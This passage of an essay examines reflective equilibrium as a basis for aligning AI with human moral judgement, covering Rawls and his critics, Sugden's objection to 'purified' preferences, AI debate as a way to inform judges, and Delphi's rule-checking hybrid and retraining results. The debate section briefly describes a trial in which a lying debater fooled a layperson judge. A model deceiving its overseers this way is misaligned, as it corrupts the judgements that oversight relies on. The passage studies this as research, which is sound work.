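The philosophers' method is to adjust principles and case judgements to each other until they fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. Rawls named it in 1971, when he argued that ethics must work from both principles and judgements. In his 1951 essay he had already allowed a principle to overturn some judgements, and *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* describes how his early work moved from treating judgements as foundations towards seeking coherence.

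The participant in the lever and footbridge experiments who felt "fooled" by physical contact made an adjustment of this kind. A model of that person's reflective equilibrium would ignore contact, so it would match the person's first answers less often.

Irving and Askell use the term for something more idealised. They imagine a person who has learned about their own biases, has all the knowledge in the world and can think for as long as they like. An aligned system would give that person's answer. They expect that people would still disagree, and suggest that a system should then choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or do nothing while people deliberate further. They admit that this won't help a driver whose brakes have failed. Nor would it help the hospital ward, where the music either plays after eight or doesn't. Other researchers also count a preference for doing nothing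 as a bias.

Critics of Rawls, including Peter Singer and R. M. Hare, have asked why our intuitive judgements deserve any authority. If principles only have to fit the judgements we start with, people who start with different prejudices may end up with different, equally coherent systems. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, answers that Rawls relies only on judgements that competent judges share, and that every moral argument has to appeal to some agreement eventually. That defence depends on the strict filter in Rawls's 1951 procedure, so it gives little support to training a model on the judgements of whichever crowdworkers responded.

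The economist Robert Sugden doubts that an ideal answer exists. Irving and Askell quote his remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational creature trapped inside an "error-prone psychological shell". *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) develops this objection against economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes.

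One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

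They then imagine Joe, who picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. If Joe had unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, but was otherwise unchanged, that still wouldn't determine whether he should want cake or fruit. Slow, deliberate thinking doesn't settle it either. Infante and colleagues point out that deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and seems to assist it, so we have no reason to assume it has a complete set of preferences of its own.

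Moral judgements can follow the same pattern as the mug example. People judged harmful policies by one standard when they considered them separately and by another when they compared them side by side. There may be no fact about the person that settles which judgement is their "real" view.

Defenders of corrected preferences reply that these preferences need not already belong to a hidden rational self. *The Econ Within or the Econ Above* distinguishes procedural rationality (how someone reasons) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). On the structural account, corrected preferences are a coherent version of what the person now wants. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, finds Sugden's critique powerful but still looks for a way to measure people's welfare without overriding their own views.

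The structural reply does without the inner agent, but it still leaves a choice between answers, because Joe could become coherent by always preferring cake or by always preferring fruit. A system trained to give people's reflective verdicts might have to choose one coherent set of preferences for them.

The objection is weaker where an independent standard exists. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. A person who approves of an assistant's work without knowing that the assistant threw away a letter is in a similar position, since they would presumably want to know. Correcting people's judgements for missing facts is therefore easier to justify than correcting them for bias.

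### Judging after an argument

We could have people reflect and then ask them what they think, rather than guess what they would think on reflection. Irving and Askell suggest asking "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" instead of "Do you prefer A or B?". The answer comes from a real person, so we don't have to assume an inner rational self, but it may depend on which arguments the person heard.

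Debate between AI systems can supply the arguments. Suppose an assistant trained this way is helping you choose a holiday. One side proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. You can judge both points even if you wouldn't have thought of them yourself.

Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust could reach fairer verdicts, while one who enjoys having their prejudices confirmed would reward debaters who confirm them. In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson chose the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest expert hadn't noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let the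 judge ask questions throughout.

Values are harder to test because there is usually no agreed answer. Irving and Askell suggest using cases where people agree on part of the answer. In an earlier experiment, economists sent employers about 5,000 CVs and found that they responded differently to otherwise identical CVs depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore measure whether hearing a debate reduces the name's influence.

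Reflection doesn't always change people's minds, as the queue-jumping experiments showed. An opponent who raises a point they had missed may be more likely to change their minds than a reminder to think.

Irving and Askell also ask whether researchers can find or train better judges. In forecasting, some amateurs consistently beat both their peers and many professionals, and brief training improved people's forecasts for a year or more. This approach is close to Rawls's idea of competent judges and has the same drawback: whoever designs the test of competence gains some of the influence that learning from the crowd was supposed to take away from designers.

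### Delphi with explicit principles

Jiang and colleagues also tried working from both ends by checking Delphi's verdicts against written principles. They took ten moral rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. The hybrid system handles a case in four steps:

1. It rewords the case in several ways and splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" contains "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
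2. It collects a positive, neutral or negative verdict from Delphi on each version and part. Another program infers likely causes and effects, such as a death, and the written rules supply further verdicts based on these.
3. It marks the pairs of verdicts that are logically inconsistent, for example when Delphi judges two wordings of the same act differently.
4. It searches for the judgement that best satisfies the logical constraints, and sets aside verdicts that don't fit.

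On its own, Delphi gave a neutral verdict on "mass genocide for greater good". But it gave negative verdicts on other wordings of the same act, as did the rule against killing, so the hybrid's final answer was negative. The hybrid can also override a rule. In the bear case, one version of the rule against killing gave a negative verdict, but the final answer was neutral. People can inspect the verdicts and see which ones the system set aside.

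The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions from users of the public demonstration, and 2.0% less accurate on the ordinary test cases. Jiang and colleagues consider this a good trade. The loss is hard to interpret because the crowd's verdicts served as the correct answers. Some of the lost agreement may be new mistakes, and some may be cases where the principles corrected a bias the crowd shared. A system that reached reflective equilibrium would be expected to disagree with the crowd sometimes, and each disagreement would lower its measured accuracy.

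The hybrid only partly carries out Rawls's method. It can ignore a rule in one case when the rule conflicts with other verdicts, but it never rewrites the rule. The researchers also had to choose Gert's rules over others and decide how a program should detect a violation, so the system still reflects some of their own values.

### Examples against principles and reasons

Jiang and colleagues also tried to correct Delphi with more examples. They selected about 78,000 questions from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three people check each of Delphi's answers. Training on the results cut wrongful rejections of human rights from 1.3% to 0.7% without reducing accuracy on the ordinary cases. Errors about religious groups rose slightly, from 0.2% to 0.4%. This looks better than the hybrid's trade-off, although the two methods faced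 different tests. The new examples also covered the kind of subject the rights test measures, whereas a rule against killing can apply to cases nobody thought to collect.

Examples can also help a model learn explicit theories. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi, and the same base model without Delphi's moral training, 100 further examples of each of several approaches to ethics:

| Approach | Base model | Delphi |
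|---|---|---|
| Justice | 47.6% | 55.6% |
| Duties | 24.7% | 49.6% |
| Virtues | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Consequences | 80.3% | 84.9% |

The cases about justice, duties and virtues came in groups of four or five slightly different versions, and a model got credit only if it judged every version in a group correctly. This comes closer than ordinary accuracy to testing whether a model matches a rule. Delphi's earlier training on everyday verdicts doubled its score on duties, so it had learned something that carried over to a stated theory. But it still failed on half of the groups about duties and most of those about virtues.

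More recent experiments suggest that reasons affect what a model learns even when the verdicts are similar. Del Pinal and colleagues used four constitutions that presumably led to refusals of much the same requests for different reasons. When the training covered only harassment, the model trained on subordination to human authority gave clearly more harmful answers than the other three. The replies may also have differed in firmness or wording, so reasons may not explain the whole gap.

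However, principles do not necessarily work better than examples. The lawyers who assessed AI-written drafts did better by comparing them than by applying written criteria, and a model can favour different replies depending on how it applies the same list of principles. Someone has to decide what a principle means for a case before it can be used to correct a verdict.

Another problem with training on people's own reasons is that the reasons they give may not be the ones that led to their judgements, as the lever and footbridge experiments suggest. A model trained on both ratings and explanations might learn one rule from the ratings and another from the explanations. The ratings are the better guide for predicting people's judgements, but if the aim is to act on what people can defend, the explanations matter more and some of the ratings should change.
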